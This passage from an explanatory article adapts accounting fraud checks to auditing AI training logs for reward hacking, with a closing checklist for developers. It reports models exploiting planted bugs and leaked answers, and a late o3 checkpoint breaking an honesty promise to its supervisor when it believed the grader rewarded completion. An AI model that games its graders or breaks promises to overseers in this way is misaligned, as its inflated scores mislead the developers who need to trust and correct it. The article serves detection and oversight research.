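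Whether a model used one planted loophole was a poor guide to whether it used another, so a clean result on one is little reassurance about others. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solution but exploited the bug in 28 percent of its trials. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast opened the solution in 56 percent and exploited the bug in 32 percent.

The researchers also report each model's win rate in games where it does not hack. As an estimate of ability, this rate has the same weakness as leaving out cheating attempts in METR's tests. It is too high if a model hacks mainly when it is about to lose.

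### Accounting tests applied to training

Three of the accounting methods have plausible versions for AI training, but so far researchers have directly tried only the reversal test.

#### Residuals from expected reward

A residual test would predict a checkpoint's pass rate on tasks of a given difficulty and look for tasks where the actual rate is higher. TRACE uses a simple baseline of this kind for effort, but a full version for reward is a proposal. Suppose an early checkpoint passes 80 percent of easy tasks, 50 percent of medium ones and 15 percent of hard ones. If its skill improves evenly, raising the log-odds of success by 0.3 on every task, the new rates should be about 84, 57 and 19 percent. If the later checkpoint passes 84, 57 and 45 percent, the hard tasks have a residual of 26 percentage points.

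Hard tasks are a sensible place to look for hacking, because Roth and colleagues found that most models hacked more as the games became harder. But a model that had learned a new technique for hard tasks would produce the same residual, so the residual is more useful for deciding which passes to audit than for estimating what share of passes were hacked. Developers who audit more hard passes for this reason have to weight the results so that hard tasks don't count for more than their share of all passes.

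#### Reversal after closing the loophole

Inflated accruals reverse by themselves, but developers have to force inflated training scores to reverse by closing the loophole and testing the checkpoint again. Wang, Pham and colleagues did this for problems with leaked answers by replacing the leaked answer with a wrong one. They counted a response as truly correct only if the model still got the problem right after the replacement.

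| Checkpoint | Accuracy with the leak | Truly correct |
|---|---|---|
| Math, step 10 | 42.0% | 30.5% |
| Math, after more training | 67.9% | 5.7% |
| Programming, step 20 | 49.5% | 19.6% |
| Programming, after more training | 81.9% | 16.2% |

In math, the reported score rose by 26 points while the true score fell by 25. A model that trained on the same problems without leaks got 48.4 percent right, so the loophole prevented a large real gain.

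The test is strict, because a wrong hint can mislead a model that would have solved the problem without one. Removing the hint would measure ability more fairly. Developers should also test the earlier checkpoint under the same new conditions, since the change itself may break some honest solutions. The main limitation is that developers can close only the loopholes they know about. TRACE may help them find others. When the researchers sorted responses by effort and had a language model compare the two groups, the model identified the leaked ID numbers without being told about them.

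#### Bunching above a pass mark

Accounting researchers check whether more firms than expected report profits just above zero. The equivalent check in training requires a graded score with a cutoff, such as a reward for any program that passes at least 80 of 100 tests. A smooth curve might predict 60 programs with 78 or 79 passes and 60 with 80 or 81. If the log contains 30 and 90 instead, about 30 programs may have moved from just below the cutoff to just above it.

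This test is also only a proposal, and scores could cluster just above the cutoff for an innocent reason. An agent that sees its score may fix real bugs until it reaches 80 and then stop. Changing the cutoff to 90 would show whether the agent aims for the cutoff, but not whether it gets there by fixing real bugs. Developers could check that by comparing held-out results for programs just above and just below the cutoff. If programs that passed 80 or 81 visible tests do no better on the held-out tests than those that passed 78 or 79, the extra passes probably don't reflect real improvement.

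### Checkpoints that side with the grader

None of these tests shows why a model does good work. A model that tries to satisfy its grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the Apollo Research and OpenAI experiment mentioned earlier, distinguished the two kinds of model by changing what models believed about the grader.

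The researchers made two copies of a checkpoint and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's said the reverse. The researchers did not put these claims in the prompt because a model might recognize them as a test. The documents had to describe two authorities in conflict because, in early trials with only one, models inferred that everyone else shared its preference.

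To check the method, they trained one model to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. The method identified the right authority each time. They then applied it to checkpoints from one training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could finish only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

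| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. In 14 programming evaluations of harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, later checkpoints also tended to side more with the grader. Their choices changed little when the conflict was between other authorities, such as users and leadership.

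The 16 points may understate how much the grader mattered at the early checkpoint, because both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking there well below its usual rate, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty. The results also come from a single run, and the trend varied between evaluations.

If the grader accepts only correct work, a model that sides with the grader has to do correct work, so its gains are real rather than inflated. But those gains are less likely to carry over to settings with weaker checks. Developers could not learn this from the training log, however carefully they audited it, because the difference appears only when the model's beliefs change.

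### What to log and what to check first

A useful log lets developers rescore the same work under different rules. For each rollout, it should contain the prompt, the full response with any written reasoning, every command and file change, the result of each test, and each component of the reward. Developers also need the version of the verifier, a copy of the starting files, and checkpoints from throughout the run. Without checkpoints, they cannot calculate fingerprints, read activations, or repeat a task after closing a loophole.

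The checks make most sense in roughly this order, starting with the cheapest.

1. Plot the reward and its components against a held-out score. Verma also recommends starting with the components, together with a review of the model's behavior, when reward rises and evaluation results fall.
2. Search the file changes for edits to tests, timers and scoring code. This finds much of the measurement tampering but little grader-directed output.
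3. Audit random passes and some rejected responses from at least three checkpoints, and calculate the clean pass rate with its margin of error. A middle checkpoint alone can miss hacking that stops and later returns.
4. Close any loophole the audit finds, then test the early and late checkpoints again under the same conditions.
5. Measure the detectors' error rates on the audited responses before running them on the rest of the log. Audit some responses they did not flag, because those may contain a kind of hack that nobody expected.

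The random audit comes before the detectors because a detector finds mainly the hacks its designers had in mind.
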